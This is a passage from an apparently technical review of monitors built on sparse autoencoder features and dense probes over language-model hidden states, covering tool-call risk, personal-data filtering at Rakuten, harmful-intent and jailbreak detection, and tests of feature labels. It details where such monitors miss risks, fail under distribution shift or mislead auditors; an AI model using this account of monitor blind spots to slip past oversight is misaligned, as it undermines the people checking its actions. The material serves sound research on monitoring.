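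A monitor that reads these features at the paragraph would raise the same alarm in a short document, where the paragraph affects the recommendation, and in a long one, where it does not. A monitor that reads them at the last token would miss the risk even in the short document. The 24 features therefore show that the model has read about a risk, but they don't show at either position whether that risk affected its advice.

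The null result at the last token applies only to those 24 features. The model computes its recommendation from the last token's final hidden state, so two documents that lead to different probabilities must have different final hidden states. By that point, the difference may be only a slight shift towards "sell", which features chosen for sentences about debt and lawsuits would not detect. Features selected on last tokens might do better, as they did for correctness in the Llama experiments on MMLU.

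### Where the influence travels

Liu and Liu also tried to change the recommendation through the features. They combined the 24 decoder directions into eight and removed these from the hidden states of the risky paragraph at layer 16, which had no more effect than removing random directions. Removing or restoring the same directions at the last token changed the probability by at most half a point, no more than in the controls. These results give no reason to think that the features carry the paragraph's influence, though the features could still matter, since later layers may rebuild what was removed.

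Interventions on the model's memory worked much better. Qwen3.5 combines ordinary attention, which can draw on any earlier token, with layers that compress all earlier tokens into a running summary of fixed size. The two versions of a document differ only in one paragraph, so the researchers could process both to the end of that paragraph, swap the summaries and let the model continue. In 2,000-token documents, giving the risky version the neutral version's summary removed about 65% of the paragraph's influence. Giving the neutral version the risky version's summary created about 44% of that influence, although the risk appeared nowhere in the text. Blocking all attention to the paragraph removed 44% to 48%. These shares overlap because attention and the running summary affect each other.

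An SAE trained on the residual stream can detect what the running summary contributes only after a layer has written it into a token's hidden state, and by then that information may no longer look like a risk.

The feature analysis covers only one model and paragraphs that the researchers wrote. The same 9B model did not respond to actual risk disclosures in real filings, even in short excerpts. Liu and Liu write that they chose this base model because the SAEs they need exist only for base models, but *Qwen-Scope* also includes SAEs for every layer of the chat version of Qwen3.5-27B. The risky paragraph raised that model's sell probability by 10.5 points at 2,000 tokens and 3.4 points at 128,000, so repeating the analysis on the chat model would be a stronger test of whether the last token lacks the signal.

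How the software passes information to the model also matters. When the researchers had the 9B model summarise each document in sections and decide from its notes, the notes omitted the risky fact in all 24 cases at 2,000 tokens. Risk features could have been strongly active while the model read the paragraph, even though the fact never reached the notes. Asking the model to state the relevant risk just before the decision, with the document still in its context, raised the paragraph's effect at 128,000 tokens from 0.4 to 8.5 points.

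### Personal data in Rakuten's traffic

Rakuten, a Japanese e-commerce company, wanted to remove personal data from messages to its AI agents before sending them to outside model providers. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes the monitor that the two companies built. Here risk is a property of the text, such as whether a string is someone's phone number, so the labels are much clearer than those for tool risk. Success on this task is therefore little evidence of how well a monitor would detect doubt or harm.

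The monitor uses a separate model, Llama 3.1 8B, which runs alongside the agent's main model and reads each message. An SAE with 32,768 features encodes every token's hidden state after layer 12. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then classifies each token as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or as none of these. Rakuten needed labels for single tokens so it could remove the personal data and keep the rest of the message.

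The companies could not train on real customers' data, so they trained on synthetic messages in English and Japanese that a language model had written. They then tested on real traffic, which had more varied formats and a different mix of personal data. They put recall first, because a missed address leaks. The comparisons came out as follows:

| Alternative | Result against the SAE probe |
|---|---|
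| Dense probe | Lower recall on real data |
| Attention probes (learn which tokens to weight) | Lower recall on real data, but closer |
| DeBERTa, a much smaller language model fine-tuned for the task | Equal recall for exact matches, higher for partial ones |
| The same Llama model, prompted to find personal data | F1 of 51%, against 96% |
| GPT-5 Mini as a judge | Similar performance at about 10 times the cost |
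| Claude Opus 4.1 as a judge | Similar performance at about 500 times the cost |

The SAE probe is cheaper only than large judge models. DeBERTa does at least as well as the probe and is much smaller than the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so it should take less compute. Goodfire argues that a company already running the Llama model can add more probes at almost no cost, whereas a fine-tuned model needs more training for each new task. This argument makes sense for a company enforcing dozens of rules, but not for one enforcing a single rule.

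Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells interpretability tools and Rakuten is a customer. Its sales page, *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, gives the saving as 15 to 500 times, while the research post gives it as 10 to 500. The post does report the results that favour DeBERTa, and it also reports that the dense probe beat the SAE probe on English-only synthetic data.

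In Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a podcast interview from February 2026, Goodfire's head of product, Myra Deng, said that probes on raw hidden states had often beaten SAE probes in the company's work on hallucinations, harmful intent and personal data. She attributed the exception at Rakuten, where SAE probes did better, to noisier data. Her explanation is consistent with an experiment in which the researchers deliberately mislabelled between 1% and 50% of the training examples and found that the SAE probes generally held up better.

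Goodfire offers several other possible reasons, including the large gap between synthetic and real messages and the amount of Japanese text. Its SAE also has a fairly small dictionary, which should cause less feature splitting. The dictionary is 8 times the size of the hidden state, while most earlier comparisons used 32 times. The study did not test these factors separately, so it does not show which ones another company would need to reproduce the result.

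### Alarm load, recalibration and audits

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the alarm triggers. At Rakuten, a false alarm removes a harmless word from a message, which may make the agent's reply slightly worse. A false alarm about a tool call may stop the agent until a person reviews the call. At a base rate of 1%, the GPT-OSS monitor would raise about 287 alarms in 10,000 calls. If each takes three minutes to review, that is more than 14 hours of work, nearly 11 of them on false alarms. The monitor could still be useful as a first filter that sends about 287 calls, instead of all 10,000, to a slower and more accurate check.

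Recalibrating for rare events takes a lot of labelling. To measure a recall of about 71% to within 10 percentage points, a company needs about 80 high-risk calls. If these are 1% of traffic, it would have to label about 8,000 randomly chosen calls. Labelling only the calls that the monitor flags takes far less work, but it reveals false alarms and not missed high-risk calls, so the company also needs to label some unflagged calls.

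Tatsat and Shater's case for SAEs rests on their value to auditors. They rate this value as high in a comparison table, but the rating is their own judgement, and none of these studies measured that value. At a base rate of 1%, the SAE probe would also raise about 126 more false alarms per 10,000 calls than the dense probe and catch about six fewer high-risk calls. An experiment could test the value to auditors by giving reviewers the same flagged calls with and without feature labels and comparing how quickly and accurately they decide. A company could also use the dense probe to raise alarms and SAE features only to help explain them.

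Feature labels can also mislead an auditor. The risk monitor combines up to 1,000 features, so a handful of labels explains only part of an alarm. A more serious error is possible with the financial documents. An auditor who sees that risk features were strongly active on a paragraph about a debt limit might conclude that the model's recommendation took the limit into account, which would be wrong for Qwen3.5-9B at 128,000 tokens. The auditor can test this directly, without an SAE, by rerunning the model with the paragraph replaced by neutral text.

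## Comparisons with simpler monitors

In the tool-call study, the dense probes did better than the SAE probes on most measures, but the study covered a single task and aimed to build a monitor, not to compare methods. Other studies were designed mainly to test whether SAE features beat simpler methods. The largest of these gave negative results, and much of its disagreement with more positive studies comes from differences in which tokens each method reads.

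### A toolkit with and without SAE probes

For *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels. The tasks range from easy ones, such as deciding whether a named athlete plays basketball, to hard ones, such as guessing whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page. They ran each text through Gemma-2-9B and took the last token's hidden state at layer 20.

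They trained five ordinary methods directly on that hidden state: logistic regression, logistic regression on the data's main directions of variation, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. For the SAE probes, they encoded the hidden state with Gemma Scope SAEs of 16K, 131K and 1M features, kept the 16 or 128 features whose average activations differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on those.

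Researchers tested whether adding SAE probes to five ordinary methods would improve results. For each dataset, they picked the method with the best AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on test data, first without SAE probes among the options and then with them. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on both sets, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 on validation data and 0.88 on test data. Adding the SAE probe to the options would then lower the test AUROC by 0.02, because the probe has the better validation score.

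With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples per dataset, this procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers had expected this because dense probes do well when data is plentiful. They hoped SAE probes would help under harder conditions, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to overfit.

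| Condition | What the researchers varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful gain at any ratio |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No average gain over logistic regression |
| Shifted data | Eight tasks with translated or otherwise altered test texts | Often worse than logistic regression |

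The last two rows compare one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, because validation data that is mislabeled or from the wrong source is a poor guide for choosing a method. On Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers repeated all the experiments except those with shifted data and again found no advantage for SAE probes.

The study used test scores to decide which SAEs to include, which helps SAE probes a little. But it used layer 20 because the ordinary methods did best there, and a probe with 16 features might do better at another layer. Including several SAE probes also gives the selection procedure more chances to pick one that did well on validation data by luck. That can't fully explain the SAE probes' weaker results, since they also had lower average scores in a direct comparison.

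In one of the shifted tasks, detecting the phrase "living room", a single SAE feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text. When the researchers translated the prompts into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64 because the feature does not activate on the French phrase. A language model labelled the feature as responding to mentions of living rooms or parlors, so a user reading the label would not learn that the feature works only in English.

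### How a more hopeful result changed

The same group had earlier been more positive in an online post covering about 60 datasets, concluding that SAE probes were a useful addition to the toolkit, especially when data was scarce or the labels were bad. SAE probes beat the best ordinary method in 27% of the combinations of dataset and training size, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 examples. With 30% of the training labels flipped, they won on more than 40% of datasets.

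In February 2025 the researchers added a note calling their new results "substantially more negative". The toolkit test takes into account that a method that wins 27% of the time can still be useless to a practitioner who can't tell in advance when it will win. The researchers also nearly doubled the number of datasets and replaced the million-feature SAE in the label-noise test with one that has 16K features. The reversal on noisy labels may therefore be partly due to the change of SAE, which they did not test separately.

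They had also been excited about using features to find faults in datasets, and later found that logistic regression could expose the same faults.

### Reading one token or all of them

A probe that reads only the last token can miss something that appears in the middle of a text. On one dataset about biological weapons, researchers at Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each feature's highest activation over all tokens. Their dense baseline likewise used the highest value of each raw coordinate, which is a weak method because a raw coordinate seldom represents a single concept.

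Kantamneni and colleagues built a better baseline, an attention probe that learns two directions in the hidden state. The first gives each token a relevance value, which is converted to a weight, and the second gives it a score. The probe's output is the weighted sum of the scores. For example, if two tokens have relevance values of 0 and 2, their weights are 0.12 and 0.88. If their scores are 1 and 3, the output is 0.12 × 1 + 0.88 × 3, or about 2.8.

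| SAE probe reads | Dense baseline reads | Datasets on which the SAE probe wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or maximum, whichever validates better | Last token or attention over all tokens, whichever validates better | 8.7% |

More than half of the apparent gain from pooling disappeared once the baseline also used the whole text. These percentages are based on small counts, consistent with 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, although the reported number of datasets is 60.

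The most positive result on safety tasks comes from Gallifant and colleagues, who tested jailbreak detection, harmful-prompt screening and toxicity detection in several languages, using Gemma 2 models. On multilingual toxicity, SAE features reached an F1 of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for probes on hidden states. But the SAE probe summed each feature over all the tokens, while the hidden-state probe read only the last one, so some or all of the gain may come from reading more of the text.

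Gallifant and colleagues' best method also turned each summed activation into 0 or 1. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on their own pooled features, the results got worse, but this was not an exact replication because they took the maximum instead of the sum. Gallifant and colleagues say future work needs to establish how far the disagreement depends on the task. In their own results, a probe using only the 10 to 50 features that differed most between classes had a higher mean F1 across languages and layers than one using the full set, although the full set had the highest peak F1.

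In a second experiment, closer to monitoring for errors, Gallifant and colleagues used features from a question to predict whether the chat version of Gemma 2 9B would answer it correctly. Macro-F1 was above 0.80 when the prompt included the right supporting text, and about 20 points lower when they removed that text or replaced it with misleading text. Features from the much smaller Gemma 2 2B predicted the larger model's errors about as well as the larger model's own features did. If this result holds in other settings, a company could run the monitor on a small model with public SAEs. The SAE probes again generally beat the hidden-state probes, but the comparison has the same problem with tokens.

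### Detecting harmful intent under shift

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a narrower comparison of probes that detect whether a user is asking for help with something harmful, regardless of whether the model refuses. They used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, with 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples. The out-of-distribution examples came from different datasets and included ways of disguising harmful requests, and of making harmless ones look alarming, that were absent from the training data.

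The team expected dense probes to win on familiar data and sparse probes to win on shifted data. A dense probe has thousands of weights and can pick up accidental patterns in its training set, whereas a probe with a few meaningful features should have less room to do so. They found the opposite:

| Probe | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Dense probe on the hidden state | AUROC of 1.0 | AUROC of 0.999 |
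| Best single SAE feature | Too weak to fit the training set | Below the dense probe, though the best one came close in some cases |
| About 20 SAE features | Near-perfect | Distinctly worse than the dense probe |
| Dense probe on the reconstruction, original SAE | 0.002 below the dense probe | 0.048 below |
| Dense probe on the reconstruction, SAE fine-tuned on chats | 0.002 below | 0.039 below |

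The last two rows come from an experiment that separates the effect of the SAE from the effect of choosing features. The researchers trained a dense probe on the SAE's full reconstruction of the hidden state, so the probe could use everything the SAE had kept. On familiar data, it did almost as well as a dense probe on the hidden state itself. On shifted data, if the hidden-state probe's AUROC was 0.999, the reconstruction probe's was about 0.951, and the chance that a random harmless prompt scores higher than a random harmful one rose from about 0.1% to about 5%. Part of the signal that holds up under shift must be in the reconstruction error.

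Smith and colleagues also checked whether they had used the wrong SAEs. The original chat SAEs in Gemma Scope were trained on ordinary web text formatted as user prompts, not real conversations. Fine-tuning them on the chat model's own conversations closed only about half the gap to the dense probe. Training SAEs from scratch on conversations worked about as well as fine-tuning, as did adding the probe's own prompts to the training data.

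SAEs could not have clearly won this comparison, because the dense probe had almost no room for improvement. The comparison does show that SAE probes can fall short by enough to matter on a task where a method that needs very little compute succeeds. After these results and similar ones from other groups, the team gave basic SAE research a lower priority, but said SAEs remained useful for exploring unexplained behaviour.

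### Is the concept missing, or did the SAE miss it?

Smith and colleagues suggest that the result may arise because "harmful intent" is not a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would spread it over many features. Alternatively, the model may represent the relevant concepts cleanly, but the SAE has learned them badly or left some out. They suspect a mixture of the two. These explanations are hard to tell apart in a real language model because nobody knows its true features.

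*SynthSAEBench* (2026) builds artificial hidden states from features that the researchers chose. The best SAE design detected these features with an F1 of about 0.88, while logistic regression on the hidden states reached 0.974. Every concept tested was one of the chosen features, so the gap cannot be due to concepts missing from the hidden states. But the logistic regression probes had labels from two million hidden states, and the comparison covered only the 4,096 most common features, so it does not show how the methods would compare on a rare feature with 50 labels.

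Dense probes can fail under shift too. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that linear probes and SAEs both break down when familiar concepts appear in new combinations. When a model represents more features than it has dimensions, a linear boundary that separates the mixtures in the training data may misclassify new ones. For SAEs, the study examines whether the dictionary or the encoder causes the failure. One way to find out is to keep the dictionary and replace the encoder with a slower search for the best short list of features for each hidden state. The near-perfect dense probe for harmful intent passed one kind of shift, but it could therefore still fail under another.

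### When the monitor's size matters

SAE features might still be worthwhile if they gave the same accuracy with a smaller monitor. Mallagundla and Patel tested this with TopicScope, their token-by-token topic monitor. They trained three kinds of small network on its SAE features from ten layers, and again on the raw hidden states from those layers. The three were a GRU, which updates a running summary at every token; a ConvNeXt, which processes a window of recent tokens; and a Transformer, which can use all the tokens so far.

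The results depend heavily on how they chose the features. For the GRU on Gemma 3 4B, with 150 features per layer in every case, macro-F1 was as follows:

| Input to the GRU | Macro-F1 | Uses topic labels to choose features? |
|---|---|---|
| Features with the largest summed activation | 87.4 | No |
| Strongest 150 features on each token | 92.4 | No |
| Features chosen by group lasso | 96.3 | Yes |
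| Features chosen by F-statistic | 96.4 | Yes |
| Raw hidden states | 96.3 | Not applicable |

Testing only the summed-activation rule would suggest that using an SAE lowers macro-F1 by nine points. The gap was larger when the monitor ran on Gemma's own responses. With features selected by summed activation, the GRU assigned 69% of the tokens to a topic that the user had asked about, compared with 95% for both the F-statistic features and the raw hidden states. On the smaller Gemma 3 1B, the summed-activation rule reached 94.5 on the test set, so a rule that works on one model can fail on the next larger one.

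When the features are well chosen, monitors that use them are close in accuracy to monitors that use raw hidden states. The next table compares the two on Gemma 3 4B, using the F-statistic features, and gives sizes in millions of parameters. A static monitor also needs the encoder rows for its 1,500 features, which add another 3.84 million parameters.

| Network | Macro-F1, SAE | Macro-F1, raw | Size, SAE network only | Size, SAE with encoder rows | Size, raw |
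|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 96.4 | 96.3 | 2.1 | 5.9 | 20.7 |
| ConvNeXt | 95.5 | 97.5 | 3.6 | 7.4 | 9.7 |
| Transformer | 95.0 | 94.9 | 1.4 | 5.2 | 7.6 |

Mallagundla and Patel emphasise that the SAE-based networks are several times smaller and stay the same size as the language model grows. These sizes leave out the encoder rows, which are more than twice as long on the 4B model as on the 1B one. If the rows are included, the SAE monitor is 3.5 times smaller with the GRU, but only about 1.3 to 1.5 times smaller with the other two networks. Even the largest monitor in the table is about half a percent of the size of the language model it monitors.

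The raw-state networks are large because they take 25,600 numbers per token as input. Compressing each layer's hidden state to 150 numbers with principal component analysis would shrink them in the same way, and the compression would need as many stored weights as the encoder rows. Mallagundla and Patel did not test this. The compressed inputs would have no names, though, whereas a person can look up each feature that the SAE monitor uses.

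### Sparse monitors without an SAE

A monitor can be sparse without using an SAE. In *ForeSight*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) use a model's hidden states just after the first generated token to predict whether its whole response will be harmful. At each layer, they train a linear classifier with a lasso-style penalty and keep the raw coordinates it weights most heavily. They then group coordinates that rise and fall together across the training responses and replace each group with its average. A small neural network takes the averages from all the layers as input, with more weight on layers whose classifiers did well on validation data.

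The researchers tested ForeSight on responses by Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to prompts from five safety benchmarks. Three judge models labelled each response, and the researchers kept only those on which the judges agreed. ForeSight had the highest F1 in nine of the ten combinations of model and benchmark, beating an existing detector that uses dense hidden states from the same token.

Some of these leads rest on very few cases. On one benchmark, Qwen3-8B gave so few harmful answers that a text classifier had an accuracy of 98.94% and an F1 of 49.73. If F1 is the average over the two classes, a monitor that never raises an alarm would get the same scores on 94 responses, one of them harmful. ForeSight's scores, 98.94% and 83.06, fit a monitor that caught that response and raised one false alarm. Its lead of 26.5 points over the strongest baseline therefore depends on a single harmful response.

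The evidence that sparsity itself helps is also weak. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B, reducing the input from 92,160 numbers to 648 raised accuracy from 74.4% to 79.1%. The table for this test labels these figures F1, but they match the accuracy column in the main results. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 86 responses, on which the smaller input would have given four more right answers. It is unclear where 92,160 comes from, since it is not a multiple of the 4,096 numbers in each Llama hidden state.

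The experiment supports the claim that a monitor using a small part of the hidden states can do about as well as one using all of them, with no SAE to train or download. It doesn't solve the problem of distribution shift. When Wang and colleagues trained the Llama monitor on one benchmark and tested it on the other four, its average F1 was between 42 and 59, while random guessing on balanced data would score 50. ForeSight still did better than the other trained detectors in this test. Its coordinates have no labels, so it gives an auditor no explanation of an alarm.

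*Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) applies a similar idea to wrong answers. It uses ten numbers per layer to describe how the running sum of the feed-forward updates moves from layer to layer. This path tends to settle towards its end point on correct answers and to curve and double back on errors. A sparse logistic regression then selects the useful numbers, both alone and in combination with the model's confidence, because a curved path is a stronger sign of error when the model seems sure of its answer.

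### Uncertainty is a harder contest

The three-feature monitor on MMLU and the rivalry measure on PopQA both detected errors less well than the model's own output probabilities. Newer work shows that even dense probes may have trouble outperforming these probabilities.

*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) compares monitors that predict how sensitive a language model is to shortcuts in physics problems. A baseline fitted to entropy had an AUROC of 0.727, and the dense probe scored 0.033 higher. With only 135 problem families, the 95% interval for that difference runs from −0.074 to +0.141, so the data are consistent with either a useful gain or a loss. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, entropy missed 64% of the sensitive families and the probe missed 71%.

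The probe has a practical advantage because it gives its estimate before the model starts to answer. The study recommends fitting the entropy baseline on the same data as the probe and testing the difference between them on the same cases, which SAE studies of uncertainty have seldom done. Without that test, there is no way to know how much of the apparent gains in this field are real.

### Known and unknown concepts

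Peng and colleagues attribute the negative results to the fact that, in each case, the researchers already knew which concept they wanted, such as basketball players or harmful intent, and had labels for it. They point to AxBench, another large comparison, in which four simpler methods, including logistic regression and prompting a model, beat SAEs at detecting 500 prespecified concepts. A dense probe can use labels to search directly for the best direction, but an SAE learns its dictionary without them, so its directions can fit the task only by chance.

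They think SAEs are better suited to finding concepts that nobody has specified. For example, a researcher may know which headlines got many clicks without knowing why. SAE features give a list of candidate explanations, such as "surprise". Surprise is a familiar idea, but the researcher didn't know beforehand that it predicted clicks.

Monitoring for errors falls somewhere between the two cases. Each answer has been marked right or wrong, but what distinguishes the wrong answers may be unknown. It would be sensible to use SAE features to look for what the errors have in common, and a dense probe to detect them. Mallagundla and Patel cite similar advice from Goodfire, the company behind the Rakuten monitor, whose September 2026 guide recommends against using an SAE when the target concept is known in advance.

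The best evidence for this exploratory use is that SAE features have helped find faults in data. Smith and colleagues noticed that a feature for question marks separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones, because the harmful prompts were all instructions, while the harmless set included questions. They fixed this and other formatting differences before running the comparison, so the dense probe also benefited from the discovery. They doubt they would have noticed the problem using only dense probes. The same method works for a probe on a model without SAEs, because the fault is in the data and any model with good SAEs can help find it.

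Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT text, a feature active on punctuation distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT text was more likely to end with a full stop. On three news-topic tasks, a single feature reached an AUROC of about 0.99, apparently by responding to the length of the text. They also found many errors in CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. A feature that is active on ungrammatical text flagged "An example of these substances be tobacco", which CoLA labels as grammatical. The majority vote of three language models differed from CoLA's label for 25% of a sample of sentences.

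On the sentences with disputed labels, the single SAE feature agreed with the vote more often than a dense probe did, because it had never learned the faulty labels. Its overall accuracy was about the same, so it must have done worse on the other sentences. A dense probe could also expose the faults. The researchers found the tobacco sentence again when they looked at sentences labelled grammatical that the probe most confidently classified as ungrammatical. They found the punctuation cue by running the probe over millions of tokens of ordinary text, where it was most active on punctuation. But a dense probe gives only one direction to inspect, while an SAE can show several separate cues, including weaker ones.

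Goodfire argues that most comparisons may underrate SAE probes because they use clean labels and little distribution shift. This criticism applies poorly to the two main comparisons, because Kantamneni and colleagues flipped up to half of the labels and both groups tested shifted data. But neither group tested a monitor trained on synthetic text and run on real traffic, the setting where Goodfire's SAE probe outperformed a dense one.

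The clearest gain for SAE features is in detectors that are trained only on safe text and flag whatever looks unusual. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026), switching one existing detector of this kind from hidden states to 16,384 SAE features raised its average AUROC from 0.692 to 0.806 on models with at least eight billion parameters. The paper's explanation is that similar texts share a small set of active features, so the detector needs to learn only a few features for each kind of text.

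A company could use a detector like this before it has seen any incidents. Once it has collected some, it could train a dense probe on them, and the comparisons that used labeled data suggest that the probe would eventually do better. How many incidents this would take is an open question worth testing, since a company monitoring for rare harms may have very few for a long time.

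## Tests of the features themselves

A classifier can make good use of an SAE feature even if nobody knows what the feature means, but people who act on single features need to know. An auditor who reads a label as the reason for an alarm needs the feature to respond to what the label names, not to something that often accompanies it. An operator who takes an inactive "uncertainty" feature as a sign that the model was sure also needs the feature to activate every time the model is uncertain.

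### Inserting words to trigger a feature

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features that many researchers would label "reasoning". They compared worked solutions to maths problems and other questions with ordinary text, and recorded each feature's highest activation on each 64-token piece of text. For each model and layer, they kept the features with the largest effect sizes, up to 100.

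A feature chosen this way might respond only to words that are common in reasoning, such as "wait". The researchers therefore found the tokens on which each feature was most active, inserted a few of them into the ordinary text and measured how much the activation rose, again as an effect size. They tried several ways of inserting the tokens, including at the start and in place of random words, and classified each feature by its strongest response. These are the counts for features chosen on the maths solutions:

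| Strongest effect of the inserted words | Gemma 3 4B, layer 22 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Large (0.8 or more) | 63 | 6 |
| Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | 9 | 7 |
| Small (0.2 to 0.5) | 18 | 23 |
| Negligible | 10 | 42 |

Gemma-2-9B looks much better here, so the next test matters most for that model. Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each surviving feature responds to, then wrote two kinds of counterexample. A false positive is text without reasoning that activates the feature at more than half its highest value on reasoning text. A false negative is a paraphrase of a reasoning text that keeps the meaning but lowers the activation below a twentieth of that value. For a feature that peaks at 8, a false positive must exceed 4 and a false negative must fall below 0.4. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each.

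Ma and colleagues sampled 40 of the 99 surviving features from Gemma-2-9B, 20 for each of their two reasoning datasets, and none passed. In the main experiments on other models, none of 248 passed. Many of the features responded to a formal academic style or to phrases that introduce a plan, such as "Let's break down". A few genuine reasoning features could remain among the Gemma-2-9B features that were not sampled.

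The protocol is strict, and some of its results are probably too harsh. Ma and colleagues compared the altered text with the original, not with text containing random insertions, so some small effects may come from the disruption itself. Taking the strongest of several responses also favours the conclusion that words drive the feature. A positive control would help, because ten rounds of searching by a strong model might make almost any feature fail, including one that does respond to meaning. The researchers say that their results don't rule out information about reasoning spread over many features, and that a feature that fails can still be useful for analysis or steering.

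They also explain why sparse training might favour surface cues. Suppose the hidden state on reasoning text contains a fixed cue, such as the direction for "wait", at strength 1. It also contains a part of length about 1 that varies from text to text and is spread over 100 other directions. Suppose the SAE has a feature for each of these directions, and its training penalises the sum of the activations with λ = 0.5. The best code subtracts 0.25 from the size of every activation and sets any smaller than 0.25 to zero. The cue keeps 0.75 of its strength. The other directions have a typical strength of only 0.1, so few exceed 0.25, and the code keeps about 0.2% of the varying part's squared length. If that part covered only four directions, the code would keep 42%.

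This idealised calculation treats reasoning as random variation around a cue. But if a model represents doubt differently for every subject, an SAE could lose most of it in the same way and keep a feature for words like "perhaps".

### The same test for an "uncertainty" feature

Uncertainty is easier to test than reasoning in one respect. Whether a text contains reasoning is a matter of judgement, whereas anyone with access to the model can measure its answer entropy. A researcher can start by collecting questions on the same topics that the model answers with high and low entropy, and listing the words on which the feature is most active. If these include "reportedly" or "unclear", the next step is to insert them into questions the model answers confidently, insert random words into copies of the same questions, and measure both the feature and the entropy:

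| After the insertion | Entropy stays low | Entropy rises |
|---|---|---|
| Feature stays inactive | Behaves as labelled | Misses real doubt |
| Feature becomes active | Responds to the words | Consistent with the label |

The entropy column is necessary because hedging words can make a model less sure. Without it, a researcher might reject a feature that was working properly.

The reverse test is to rewrite high-entropy questions without any of the listed words. If the entropy stays high and the feature becomes inactive, the feature depended on the wording. The wrong-answer feature that Ferrando and colleagues found is an obvious candidate for both tests, because on web text it was most active in passages about undisclosed facts. One could put a news item about an unnamed victim before a question about the capital of France. If the feature becomes active while the model stays sure of "Paris",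 it responds to the topic of missing information.

### Activation size and reused prompts

Some features respond to the overall size (norm) of the hidden state. Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, gave Gemma 3 4B 85 short statements, some coherent and others contradictory, paradoxical or undecidable. For each of these four labels, Lee picked two features at layer 12 from a 16K Gemma Scope 2 SAE. Several of the features active on nearly every prompt correlated strongly with the hidden state's norm, with coefficients up to 0.91. At 0.91, the norm alone accounts for 83% of the variance in a feature's log activation.

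In the earlier worked example, making the hidden state 10% longer raises feature 3 by 35%, from 0.6 to 0.81, because the encoder subtracts a fixed bias. If hidden states were longer on difficult questions, many features would look like detectors of difficulty. A classifier that uses only the length of the hidden state would reveal this, and so would comparing right and wrong answers whose hidden states have similar lengths.

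At layer 12, a single direction explained 92% of the variation in Lee's hidden states and matched their length almost perfectly. When one direction dominates like this, reconstruction says little about which features are right, as *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves. For example, one SAE could rebuild the hidden state (10, 0, 0) as

10 × (0.5, 0.87, 0) + 10 × (0.5, −0.87, 0)

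and another as

10 × (0.5, 0, 0.87) + 10 × (0.5, 0, −0.87)

Both SAEs reconstruct the hidden state exactly, up to rounding, but a feature from one has a cosine similarity of only 0.25 with either feature from the other. Tilting the features further can bring the similarity arbitrarily close to zero. The activations of all four features depend only on the size of the hidden state, however the features are labeled. Suppressing any one feature leaves a reconstruction error as large as the hidden state, so each would look important in a suppression test.

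Lee also used the same 85 prompts to choose the features and to show their selectivity. One paradox feature was active on three of the 32 paradox prompts (9%) and on none of the others. A feature that is active on three random prompts has a 5% chance of being active only on paradoxes, so a few such features are to be expected among the SAE's 16,384. Lee calls the features candidates, not semantic identifications. The dense probes in the study were tested more fairly, because Lee kept all versions of a puzzle in the same fold. They reached a balanced accuracy of 0.79, against 0.54 for a classifier that used only the token count.

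To avoid selecting features that predict a label by chance, *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) compares each feature with an artificial copy. The copies preserve the correlations among the features but have no link of their own to the label, and a feature passes only if it predicts the label clearly better than its copy. Of the 512 features with the most activation energy, 25% passed for sentiment. The study also treats features that did worse than their copies as misleading. This seems doubtful, because a feature unrelated to sentiment is as likely to do worse than its copy as better, so some should do much worse by chance.

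### How often features miss matching cases

A feature's label is based on texts that activate the feature, so it doesn't show how often the feature fails to activate on other texts that fit the label. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured these failures for 2,061 features of a million-feature Gemma Scope SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they gave 15 activating texts to GPT-4.1-mini, asked it for ten new texts of the same kind, and counted how many activated the feature.

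Most features did well, but among 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. With only ten texts per feature, some of the 82 may have scored low by chance. A feature that normally catches 70% of cases would score 50% or less about 15% of the time, but almost never 20% or less. The failures were not due to poor generated texts. In a blind test, people judged 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of genuine activating texts.

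Features for rare risks are probably less sensitive than Tian and colleagues' results suggest. They excluded features with fewer than 15 activating examples in two million tokens, and features that often became inactive when the examples were shortened. These rules removed 79% of the features, which could easily include a feature for an unusual danger. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew. One known cause is the absorption that Chanin and colleagues found.

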